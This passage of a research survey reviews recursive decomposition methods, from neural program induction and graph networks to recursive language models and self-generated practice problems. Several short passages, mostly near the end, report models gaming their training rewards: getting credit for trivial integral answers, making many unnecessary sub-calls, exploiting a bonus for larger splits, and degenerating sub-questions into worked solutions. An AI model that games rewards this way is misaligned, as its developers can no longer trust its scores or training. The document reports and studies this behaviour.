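The sorting lists can be so short because the controller reads only the results of comparisons between numbers. In the original bubble sort, it read the numbers themselves, which would have required far more checks, so the proof covers a modified version. An early version of quicksort generalized just as well in tests but was too complicated to verify.

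The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The reference program *P* is correct. A network that faithfully copied a faulty program would pass.
- *V* is complete. The researchers partly worked out by hand which inputs can occur, and a case they missed would go unchecked.
- The pointers, comparisons and call stack never fail or run out of room.
- The two numbers in a sum have equal length and no leading zeros. A somewhat larger set of checks could remove this restriction.

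The method also needs a small set of possible inputs. If the controller had to read photographs of handwritten digits, there would be far too many possible inputs to check.

### Learning without full traces

Someone who can generate full execution traces already has a working program, which needs no training and will usually be faster than the network. But in the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, the hand-written decomposer only had to show one level of splitting, and its shortest-path procedure could not have run on its own.

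In general, learners may need some information about the steps of a computation. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, cite a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold that no learner can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, however many examples it receives. But the theorem concerns all computable functions at once, so it does not rule out learners that build in assumptions about a narrower class of tasks.

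Nowak, Bruna and Folqué (2016), in *Divide and Conquer Networks*, built in the assumption that a problem splits into smaller problems of the same kind. One network, *S*, learns to split a set of inputs in two, and another, *M*, learns to merge the answers. For a task *T*,

*T*(*X*) = *M*(*T*(*S*₁(*X*)), *T*(*S*₂(*X*)))

The system uses the same two networks at every level. Its training data includes correct answers to whole problems but no traces. The merging network learns from these answers by supervised learning, and the splitting network learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for splits that lead to better final answers.

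One of their tasks was to find the convex hull of a set of points, the corners of the shape a rubber band would make around them. They trained on sets of 6 to 50 points and compared the system with a single network that did not split:

| Points | No splitting | Learned splits | Learned splits, with a bonus for even halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| 50 | 65.6% | 83.7% | 87.0% |
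| 100 | 41.5% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| 200 | 13.5% | 52.0% | 67.2% |

Random splits gave 59.8% accuracy on 25 points, which was worse than not splitting. So recursion helped only when the network had learned to split well. Even the best version lost accuracy as the sets grew, and the approach comes with no proof. It also needs correct answers to full-size problems, which iterated amplification is meant to do without.

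### Search and tests in place of traces

In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) trained an NPI controller by reinforcement learning. Their system, AlphaNPI, replaces traces with a list of programs to learn and a test for each one. The test for a sorting program, for example, checks whether the list is in order at the end. The controller gets a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.

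*Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) simplified the controller's task by building programs from four common patterns. According to Pierrot and colleagues, that system still failed to learn simple recursive programs through reinforcement learning.

AlphaNPI finds successful sequences of steps with a tree search like AlphaZero's and trains its controller to imitate the search. It learns the simplest programs first, and the search can then use them as single moves. According to *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control* (2020), when the search picks such a program, it saves its current tree and the controller's memory on a stack and starts a new search. If a sub-program fails its test, the system discards the whole attempt, because the higher-level choices may have been right.

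The recursive version of bubble sort trained on lists of two to four numbers and the non-recursive version on lists of two to seven. The table shows how many of 40 random lists each version sorted, with and without search:

| List length | Non-recursive, with search | Non-recursive, no search | Recursive, with search | Recursive, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% | 100% | 35% |
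| 100 | 40% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Without search, the recursive controller did no better than the non-recursive one, probably because it still made occasional mistakes and had more chances to make them on longer lists.

AlphaNPI also receives much of the decomposition from its designers, who choose the sub-programs and decide which programs can call which others. Without sub-programs, a network trained on lists of up to four numbers sorted only 42% of four-number lists, even with search. In the recursive version, the environment shortens the list whenever a program calls itself.

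The environment similarly simplifies the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For each recursive call, the environment removes the largest disk. After training on two disks, the network solved puzzles with 12 disks, which take at least 4,095 moves, even without search.

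Pierrot and colleagues prove that a network can solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks if it solves the two-disk puzzle with a particular sequence of eight actions. If its recursive call solves the puzzle with one disk fewer, the controller receives the same inputs as in the two-disk puzzle, so it takes the same eight actions, which solve the larger puzzle. Many, but not all, of the trained networks found this sequence.

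### Graph networks with a call stack

In the field of neural algorithmic reasoning, networks learn to imitate textbook algorithms. Most are graph neural networks, in which each vertex has a list of numbers that it updates with information from its neighbors. During training, the networks usually receive hints, which are the correct values of the algorithm's variables at each step. Hints play much the same role as NPI's traces.

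In *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) gave such a network a stack for depth-first search. The hints in earlier work had included every vertex's predecessor, so the network could backtrack from a dead end without remembering anything. Jürß et al. restricted most hints to the current vertex and trained the network to save its state at each recursive call and restore it when the call returns.

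After training on graphs of up to 32 vertices, the new network scored 100% on graphs of 96 vertices, compared with 54% for an earlier design. Much of the gain came from changes other than the stack, since a version with the new hints but no stack or other memory scored 73%. A version whose stack stored one summary of the whole graph also scored 73%. The network scored 100% only when its stack stored separate information for each vertex.

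Jürß and colleagues write that Cai and colleagues' method does not save or restore state. This seems to be a mistake, because the method uses NPI, which does both with its call stack. But in most of Cai and colleagues' recursive programs, the recursive call comes last, so the restored state matters little.

Neural networks can learn to execute depth-first search without a separate stack. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) restrict each vertex and edge to a fixed set of states and store quantities such as distances separately. After training on graphs of at most 16 vertices, their networks made no mistakes on graphs of up to 1,600 vertices in six tasks, including depth-first search and shortest paths. On shortest paths in the largest graphs, the better of two standard networks got 84.5% of the vertices right but never got a whole graph right.

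The network has so few states that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every possible transition and guarantee that it follows the algorithm on graphs of any size, much as Cai and colleagues had done. But the network still needs hints in training, and someone has to set the number of steps it runs. Without hints, it never fully learned even breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from the start. It used its limited states to number the distances and failed on vertices beyond the distances it could number.

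Researchers are still looking for the right restrictions. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a small network with suitable weights can closely approximate one step of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes ForgetNet, a design that removes the network's memory of earlier steps, which can hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs. This resembles NPI's memory resets, but forgetting is not enough by itself. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, a version of ForgetNet got only 74% of the vertices right in depth-first search on 64-vertex graphs. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) still treats it as an open question how much of an algorithm designers must build into a network to make it reliable.

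### Learning from observed actions

Papazov and colleagues use weaker traces, which record what an expert program reads, writes and does at each step but not its internal state or any calls. Their controller moves around an unlimited grid and reads one cell at a time. It has no call stack and never resets its memory.

For decimal addition, the controller trained on 250 traces of sums with at most three digits. In the best runs, it added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each took about 50 million steps, all correct. For decimal multiplication, 10,000 traces with at most five digits were enough to reach 1,000 digits. A controller with 4,335 parameters also learned to run other programs written on the grid, including five not in its training data.

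These results suggest that networks can sometimes generalize in this way without recursion, which Cai and colleagues had argued was essential. The success of their own non-recursive addition network suggests the same. In both designs, the controller receives only a small part of the problem, and everything that grows with the problem stays outside the network. Recursion has a clearer advantage in proving that a network generalizes.

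Because this controller's memory never resets, checking a finite set of calls cannot prove it correct. Papazov and colleagues also built faulty programs for binary arithmetic that match the expert on every problem within the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. They prove that no general procedure can find a problem length up to which testing is always enough.

They therefore extract a finite-state machine from the trained network and prove that this machine follows the expert's algorithm. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them. To extend the guarantee to the network itself, they must assume that its memory never drifts far enough during a long run to change its behavior. Their tests support this assumption but do not prove it. The traces still come from an expert program that they designed by hand for each task.

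## Language models that call themselves on sub-problems

A language model can run a recursive procedure in ordinary text by passing sub-questions to copies of itself. A surrounding program opens a new context for each sub-question, inserts the answer into the original context and discards the rest of the copy's output. Each copy can pass on sub-questions of its own in the same way.

### Short contexts and growing total work

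Suppose a model has to multiply 4,738 by 2,956. It can split off the last digit of the second number and ask three sub-questions:

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 4738 × 6 | 28428 |
| 4738 × 295 | 1397710 |
| 13977100 + 28428 | 14005528 |

The model appends a zero to the second answer before the addition because 295 stands for 2,950. It splits each sub-question further in that sub-question's own context, until only sums and products of single digits remain. The first context contains none of that work. At the end it holds the question, three sub-questions and three answers, 53 digits in all.

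For two 16-digit numbers, the first context would hold at most 209 digits, about four times as many. The total work grows much faster, since the number of single-digit products rises from 16 to 256.

A chain of thought would put the same steps in a single context. That context can become too long for the model to read, and it also takes more computation, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Writing 100,000 tokens in one context takes about 5 billion comparisons for each attention mechanism, while splitting them into 200 separate contexts of 500 tokens reduces that to about 25 million.

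Yang and colleagues, who proved that short contexts are enough for very long computations, also showed that if there is a fixed limit on how many calls can be nested, recursion can solve only what a model could solve in one context by repeatedly summarizing its notes. Deeper nesting can solve more problems, but the number of waiting contexts may become exponentially large, and the system may answer the same sub-question many times unless it stores the answers. Each context must also be long enough to hold the text its call has to read.

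### Recursion of Thought

In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained language models to work this way on four kinds of arithmetic and four algorithmic tasks, such as finding the longest sequence that two lists have in common. The model writes a sub-question followed by a special marker. It answers the sub-question in a new context, and the answer replaces the marker. If the last sub-answer is also the final answer, as in the multiplication above, the parent context doesn't have to wait for it, so waiting contexts don't accumulate over a long chain of calls.

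Programs that carry out the standard school methods generated the training data, so it included the correct way to split the problem at every step. Each training example was a single context. The model learned to generate the right sub-questions and combine the answers, without having to predict sub-answers that other calls would supply.

After this training, GPT-3 reached nearly perfect accuracy on all the tasks, including 48-digit addition and 16-digit multiplication. Solving one problem could take tens of thousands of tokens, although GPT-3 could read only 2,048 at a time. A transformer with only 536,000 parameters, trained from scratch, mastered 64-digit addition and 32-digit multiplication. Models that Lee and Kim trained to write a full chain of thought were also nearly perfect, but only on problems that fit into one context. Models trained to answer directly lost accuracy fastest as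 the problems grew.

Lee and Kim estimate that when a problem has thousands of sub-problems, each one needs an accuracy above 99.9%. They couldn't get satisfactory results by prompting GPT-3 without training it.

Their models also failed to generalize to longer numbers. A model trained on 8-digit multiplication could not multiply 16-digit numbers. Lee and Kim blame the transformer architecture, but a simpler reason may be that the first context contains both numbers in full, so a longer problem produces contexts longer than any in the training data. In Cai and colleagues' recursive programs, the network reads only a few symbols at a time, however long the numbers are.

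### The same steps in one context or many

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns better when it sees each sub-problem without the rest of the work. They generated nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers and recorded every step of evaluating them. They then trained one six-layer transformer on the complete records and another on the same records split into separate contexts, one per sub-problem.

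On new expressions like those in training, both were nearly perfect once they had enough data. The table shows what happened when the records were longer than any in training:

| Length of the record, relative to the training limit | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

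With a single context, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing one of ten digits. A model given the whole record, unlike one given only the sub-problem, can learn shortcuts such as copying a value from elsewhere in the record that happens to match the answer in the training data. These shortcuts fail when the surrounding text changes. The recursive model's accuracy dropped only on the longest records, where some of the separate contexts were longer than those in training. This fits the simpler explanation for Lee and Kim's result.

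The earlier paper on recursive models makes a similar comparison on 4×4 Go. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an exact search that determines whether the player to move can force a win. The recursive model and the chain-of-thought model both identified the correct winner at least 96.9% of the time. But when the researchers also required a valid search to support the answer, the recursive model scored 96.9% and the chain-of-thought model 81.6%. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the searches exactly, compared with 1% for the chain-of-thought model.

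### Recursive Language Models

In all of these systems, the first call has to read the whole problem. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) removes that requirement by storing the input as a variable in a Python session and giving the model only the input's length and opening text. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, split it, call a language model on each piece and combine the answers.

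When the model is called from code, a three-line loop can launch thousands of calls and store their answers in variables. A model that had to write out each sub-question itself would soon fill its context. The system also shortens anything the code prints, so the model can't fill its context by printing the whole input.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, a 2025 model, and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents, which together run to at least 6 million tokens. OOLONG requires the model to classify almost every line of a long text and count the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider almost every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question:

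| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Code but no sub-calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursion depth 1 | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursion depth 2 | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursion depth 3 | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

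Code without sub-calls was almost enough for finding a few facts in a huge collection. Sub-calls helped much more when the system had to understand every line, which keyword searches can't do. The benefit of going deeper than one level is less certain, since the evaluation used only 50 questions from OOLONG and 20 from OOLONG-Pairs.

Deeper recursion hurt a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, whose OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. This model often wrote code with syntax errors, and at depth 2 the sub-calls also write code, which adds more errors.

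The method can also lower accuracy when the problem isn't a long text. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many dependent steps, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its score fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. With hints on how to split the problems, the recursive version did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject and solved 65.6% overall.

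### Reinforcement learning of self-calls

Models like GPT-5 had no special training in when to call themselves. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to teach this. The same model handles every call in the tree, and each call receives its own reward:

reward = success on its own task + λ × average success of its direct sub-calls

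The second term encourages a model to delegate if it seldom does so at first. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0.4 for one task and to zero for the other two, where the model already made enough sub-calls. When they rewarded the number of successful sub-calls instead of the average, the model made many easy, unnecessary ones, and its success on the main task eventually collapsed.

Rewarding each call for its own task also worked better than giving every call the top-level call's reward, with a final success rate of 89% versus 79%. In effect, the model generates its own easier practice problems, much as iterated amplification trains the learner on sub-questions. But the sub-answers have to be judged. In a crafting game with known recipes, a program could check them exactly, while the other two tasks used GPT-5-mini.

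The table compares these models with similarly trained models that could not call themselves. Steps and times are averages over the problems that both solved.

| Task | Success without and with self-calls | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, 8,000-token contexts | 24% / 95% | 16 / 33 | 7.1 / 9.9 |
| Crafting, contexts long enough for every task | 73% / 96% | 54 / 115 | 35.7 / 19.8 |
| Questions about long game transcripts | 20% / 32% (average score) | 7.1 / 61.5 | 12.6 / 175.4 |
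| Web research | 24% / 40% | 5.2 / 121.2 | 13.3 / 233.0 |

Self-calls helped even when the whole task fit in a single context. All the crafting models trained on medium-difficulty problems, and with ample context the recursive model solved 88% of the hard problems, while the non-recursive model solved 20%. The recursive model always took more steps, but it sometimes finished sooner because sub-calls can run in parallel. In the crafting game, 84% of sub-calls ran in parallel, compared with fewer than 2% in web research, where each search usually depends on the one before.

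Training only the top-level call can also be enough for a system to generalize to longer tasks. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained recursive language models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and the test texts up to 4 million. The recursive models' scores on the long versions rose along with their training scores, while the plain transformer's improved much less. Models that wrote code without sub-calls also generalized well on tasks that a short program could solve. Sub-calls improved generalization when the system had to interpret every piece of text.

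The skill transferred poorly to tasks that split differently. On eight harder benchmarks, this training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average score only from 46.1 to 48.5. The score rose to 58.5 with training on about 8,000 top-level examples built around suitable splits proposed by a stronger model. The resulting model, RLM-27B, made sub-calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, but used about half as many tokens.

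Zhang and colleagues then chained four tasks together, giving the model each task only after it had solved the one before. They chose tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given individually. The model completed all four in 55.2% of attempts when it worked through them in one top-level context. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%. If success on each task were independent, the model would complete all four 90% of the time, so training removed only some of the loss from chaining. However, 97.5% is probably a slight overestimate, because the tasks were chosen for their high scores.

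### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Long tasks test whether a model can follow a rule many times without a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi suits this because its rule is simple and its length is easy to control. *SmartPlay* (2023), a collection of games for testing language models, gives the recursive solution in three steps: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the others on top of it. With *n* disks, this takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.

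*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the reasoning models of the time failed completely once such puzzles passed a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves, and none with nine. Smaller models failed earlier. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then tried to put a disk on top of a smaller one.

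A small, constant error rate could cause a steep drop like DeepSeek-R1's without a sudden loss of ability. If errors are independent, 18.2% success over 255 moves means an error on about one move in 150. The same error rate over 511 moves would give only 3% success. The paper's response to critics is that long lists of moves can't be the main cause, because the models also failed on other puzzles that took only 11 or 24 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still failed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words.

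*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. In a preliminary test, several models had to write a program that prints the solution to a 15-disk puzzle, which has 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

The two tests measure different abilities. A model has to know the recursive rule to write the program, and that rule is equally short for any number of disks. Listing the moves requires applying the rule thousands of times and keeping track of every disk.

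*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested an intermediate approach, in which a model produces a fixed number of moves at each stage. On puzzles beyond its ability, the model still failed in the early stages, so shorter outputs alone were not enough. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how large a puzzle would have to be for a current model to fail.

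### A million steps without an error

A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A system has an even chance of making them all correctly if it errs on about one move in 1.5 million, and a 95% chance if it errs on about one in 20 million. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would on average make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed this puzzle with a system called MAKER. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. A fixed program launches the calls one after another, so MAKER splits the task without being recursive. It shares the recursive systems' main advantage, which is that no call sees the history of the whole run.

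Several calls make each move independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p* and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
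|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning training, and a lead of three. The run took more than 3 million calls and contained no errors.

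Voting is much less effective if each call makes many moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that makes 100 moves gets all of them right only 37% of the time, so few of the votes match. The expected compute therefore rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The formula also assumes that errors in different calls are independent. In practice, the model repeatedly made mistakes at some positions, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discarded very long or badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them. This greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

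Every prompt in MAKER contained the strategy, so the paper demonstrates reliable execution of a known method. A short conventional program could list the same moves with very little computation. The approach is more useful for tasks where each step needs a language model, but in those tasks the answers may not match word for word, and it may not be possible to say in advance what counts as one step.

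### Many calls or one pass

Distillation takes less total compute than recursion at inference time if people use the model often enough. If distillation takes as much compute as 10 million calls and the recursive method makes 100 calls per question, distillation uses less compute overall after about 100,000 questions. This assumes that the trained network can fit the computation into a single pass, which may be impossible if the network has too few layers.

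The cost of recursion is also harder to predict than that of a single pass, which is fixed whether or not the answer is right. In the GPT-5 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the typical recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but the average recursive run cost more because a few runs kept searching without finding an answer. They warn that the cost of sub-calls could explode.

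No one appears to have compared distillation and recursion at equal computation. The nearest evidence is Lee and Kim's comparison of recursive models with models that answer directly. The recursive models were far more accurate on hard problems, but they could generate tens of thousands of tokens where a direct answer takes at most a few dozen. A larger direct-answer model trained for longer might have closed some of the accuracy gap. Shin and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation, since they gave one model several calls per problem and the other extra training.

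Comparisons with chain of thought are fairer because Lee and Kim's recursive models generate almost the same number of tokens as their chain-of-thought models, and both transformers that evaluated nested expressions learned from the same recorded steps. In these comparisons, recursion helped because each call had less text to process, not because the system did more work.

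## Where the decomposition comes from

In most experiments on recursive training and recursive models, a person or a program decided how to split the task. A system that has to split tasks itself can copy a known decomposer from examples, choose steps from a fixed list of operations, or invent new sub-questions. Copying is the easiest to learn, and inventing sub-questions is the hardest.

### Copying splits and choosing known steps

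Copying works well when the decomposer follows a consistent rule. In the 2018 experiments, the imitator H' learned each hand-written rule from 6,000 to 24,000 calls. But the most faithful copy is not always the most useful. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for networks that write short programs from a fixed set of list operations.

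One network, the decomposer, proposes an intermediate result as a sub-goal. Another, the solver, picks an operation to produce it. Suppose the input is [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] and the target is [14, 4]. The correct program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the first sub-goal should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1].

A decomposer that had only learned to copy sub-goals from correct programs proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, so the proposal counts as nearly correct under a copying objective. But it is useless to the solver, because no operation that applies the same rule to every number can turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

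Zenkner and colleagues therefore trained a second decomposer both to copy and to earn a reward, which was higher when its sub-goal made the solver more likely to write the correct operation. The two decomposers used the same solver:

| Measure | Copying only | Copying and solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goal matches the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Solver writes the correct operation | 73.0% | 87.2% |
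| Whole task solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Whole task solved, longer programs than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The setup may partly explain the mismatch between the first two rows. The solver had learned to work out the next operation from the whole task, so a sub-goal could guide it without being the exact result of that operation.

The same solver still did much better overall with the reference splits, completing 94.7% of the tasks and 79.8% of those with longer programs. Copying also remained necessary, since a decomposer trained on solver feedback alone solved fewer than 20% of the tasks. On a text-editing task where the order of the steps is fixed, feedback made no difference, and both decomposers solved 94.1%.

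The reward requires a correct program for every training problem. This method can therefore improve splits only where someone already has the answers.

### One model for many kinds of split

Evans and colleagues wanted to train a single model on many kinds of split, starting with high-school mathematics. One of their examples defines *g*(*y*) = *y* − 2 and *f*(*x*) = *x* · *g*(*x*) + 3*x*³ and asks for the derivative of *f* at *x* = 1. It splits into three different tasks:

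1. Write *f* as a polynomial: 3*x*³ + *x*² − 2*x*.
2. Differentiate it: 9*x*² + 2*x* − 2.
3. Evaluate the result at *x* = 1: 9.

A program generated the problems by combining simpler ones, so running it in reverse could produce decompositions, though perhaps not at the most useful level of detail. People could also write the decompositions, but Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual way of solving problems would give the best ones, so researchers would have to find out which kinds help and teach experts to write them.

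A transformer trained on correct answers had scored 76% on problems like those in its training data and 50% on problems that went beyond that data, such as ones with larger numbers.

In another project, Evans and colleagues proposed training a model on the steps of ordinary computer programs, using a format that could also hold decompositions people wrote in plain language. They aimed to compress long computations into a single call, but expected this to be difficult because approximation errors would grow on unfamiliar inputs.

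They were not working on the projects themselves and hoped others would take them up. It is unclear whether anyone has completed the projects, but later work covers parts of them. Shin and colleagues trained models on the models' own combined answers, including answers to questions in plain language, but supplied the splits themselves. Other researchers have trained a single model to both split and solve mathematics problems, but relied on correct answers to the full problems for training.

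### Easier problems instead of parts

A model can also create its own practice problems without splitting the original problem into parts. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had language models write easier variants of hard integrals, then easier variants of those. The models then trained on these variants with reinforcement learning. A program checked each answer by comparing it with a numerical estimate of the integral over short intervals around five random points.

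The smaller model had 3 billion parameters and solved only 1% of the 100 test problems, which Simonds and Yoshiyama had chosen to be beyond its ability. They generated about 500 variants of each of 10 similar problems. After training on the variants, the model solved 82% of the test problems. When it trained on only the 10 original problems, it never solved more than 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps.

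The comparison shows that the model needed easier practice problems, but not that these had to be variants of hard problems, because there was no test with several thousand ordinary textbook integrals instead.

A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 73% on the 20-question 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Further training on about 800 variants of each question it still got wrong raised the score to 90%. The 90% figure counts a question as solved if any answer during 100 training steps was correct, so it is not comparable to a score from single attempts.

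The variants are not parts of the original problem, and *LADDER* never combines their answers into a label. In an example from the paper, the function to integrate is

(*x*² + 1) / (*x*⁴ + 2*x*² + 1)

and the successive variants are *x*² / (*x*⁴ + 1), 1 / (*x*² + 1) and 1 / *x*². The original denominator is (*x*² + 1)², so the original function simplifies to 1 / (*x*² + 1), which is the second variant. The first variant is considerably harder than the problem it was supposed to simplify. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than intended, and about 8% were effectively unsolvable.

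These failures did little damage because an outside program checked the answers. If a variant is too hard, the model earns no reward and only some computing time is lost. In iterated amplification, a bad split can produce a wrong label, which the model then learns. Relying on an outside check limits the method to problems whose answers a program can verify, and the check has to be sound. Early in the project, models got credit for trivial answers such as the integral sign itself, until Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters.

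A model that can check answers still needs a way to choose which problems are worth practicing. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward a teacher model when its practice problems improve a student's results on problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts. This measures usefulness directly but takes a lot of computation. In the version that *CompassPlay* (2026) rebuilt for comparison, scoring four groups of 64 problems takes 160 trial training steps, all of which the program then undoes.

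*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses a measure that takes less work. A model writes a new problem related to one it can't solve, and gets a higher reward if the new problem is hard but solvable. A copy of the original model also scores the problem for relevance and clarity. People developed the scoring instructions by repeatedly reading the generated problems and looking for flaws, so human judgment still helped decide which problems counted as useful.

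### Training a model to propose sub-problems

In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to invent sub-problems for competition mathematics. The model writes at least three sub-problems, then gets the original problem with this list and works through both in a single response. The sub-problems have no known answers, so all rewards depend on the final answer. A set of sub-problems earns a reward if at least one of eight attempts that use it succeeds.

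The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The trained models in each column practiced the method they were tested on:

| Model | Direct solution | With sub-problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after longer training on the hardest problems | 49.9% | 51.3% |

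The 8.6-point gap in the fourth row exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because direct training made that model worse than it was at the start. With longer training on hard problems, the gap was 1.4 points.

In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decomposer and gave its sub-questions as hints to a solver practicing problems that it usually failed. Tested without hints, the solver averaged 26.5% on eight sets of mathematics problems, compared with 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The same decomposer raised three other models' scores by about one point each.

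These sub-questions would help little in iterated amplification. In one problem, 28 of the 50 students in a class join a mathematics program, 21 join a science club and 6 join neither, and the task is to find how many join both. The decomposer's sub-questions were how to apply set theory to the information and how to set up equations. These are sensible hints, but they have no definite answers that a composition rule could combine into the correct answer, 5.

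In programming, decomposition can also help by producing many attempts from a small amount of generated code. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to divide a program into as many as six functions and write eight versions of each. With six functions, the 48 short pieces can combine into 262,144 complete programs, which are tested automatically to find the ones that work.

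With a budget of 5,000 tokens per problem, this method solved 18% of problems, while a model trained to write whole programs solved 29%. With 500,000 tokens, this method solved 48% and the whole-program model 44%. The advantage depends on the tests, because they are the only way to tell which combination to keep.

In all three projects, the splits tended to degenerate during training. When Liang and colleagues did not require at least three sub-problems, their model stopped proposing useful ones. Decugis and colleagues' model used fewer and fewer functions, and with only one, it would be writing the whole program. When a bonus for larger splits was added, the model exploited it. When Chen and colleagues rewarded average accuracy and dropped their format check, the "sub-questions" turned into a worked solution.

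The likely cause each time is that a decomposer rewarded only for the final answer gains nothing from splitting a problem that the solver handles better whole, or from leaving the solver work that the decomposer could do itself.

### Problems that may not split usefully

Some problems may be easier to learn whole than in parts. In an online discussion of iterated amplification, one participant gave the example of a network that might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements. A decomposer who knows quantum mechanics would ask sub-questions about a physical simulation, and their answers could be much harder to learn than the property itself. A decomposer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would have to ask the learner to discover it.

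Christiano and colleagues reply in general terms that a split only has to help a little, and that the learner may find its own way to solve the problem as a whole.

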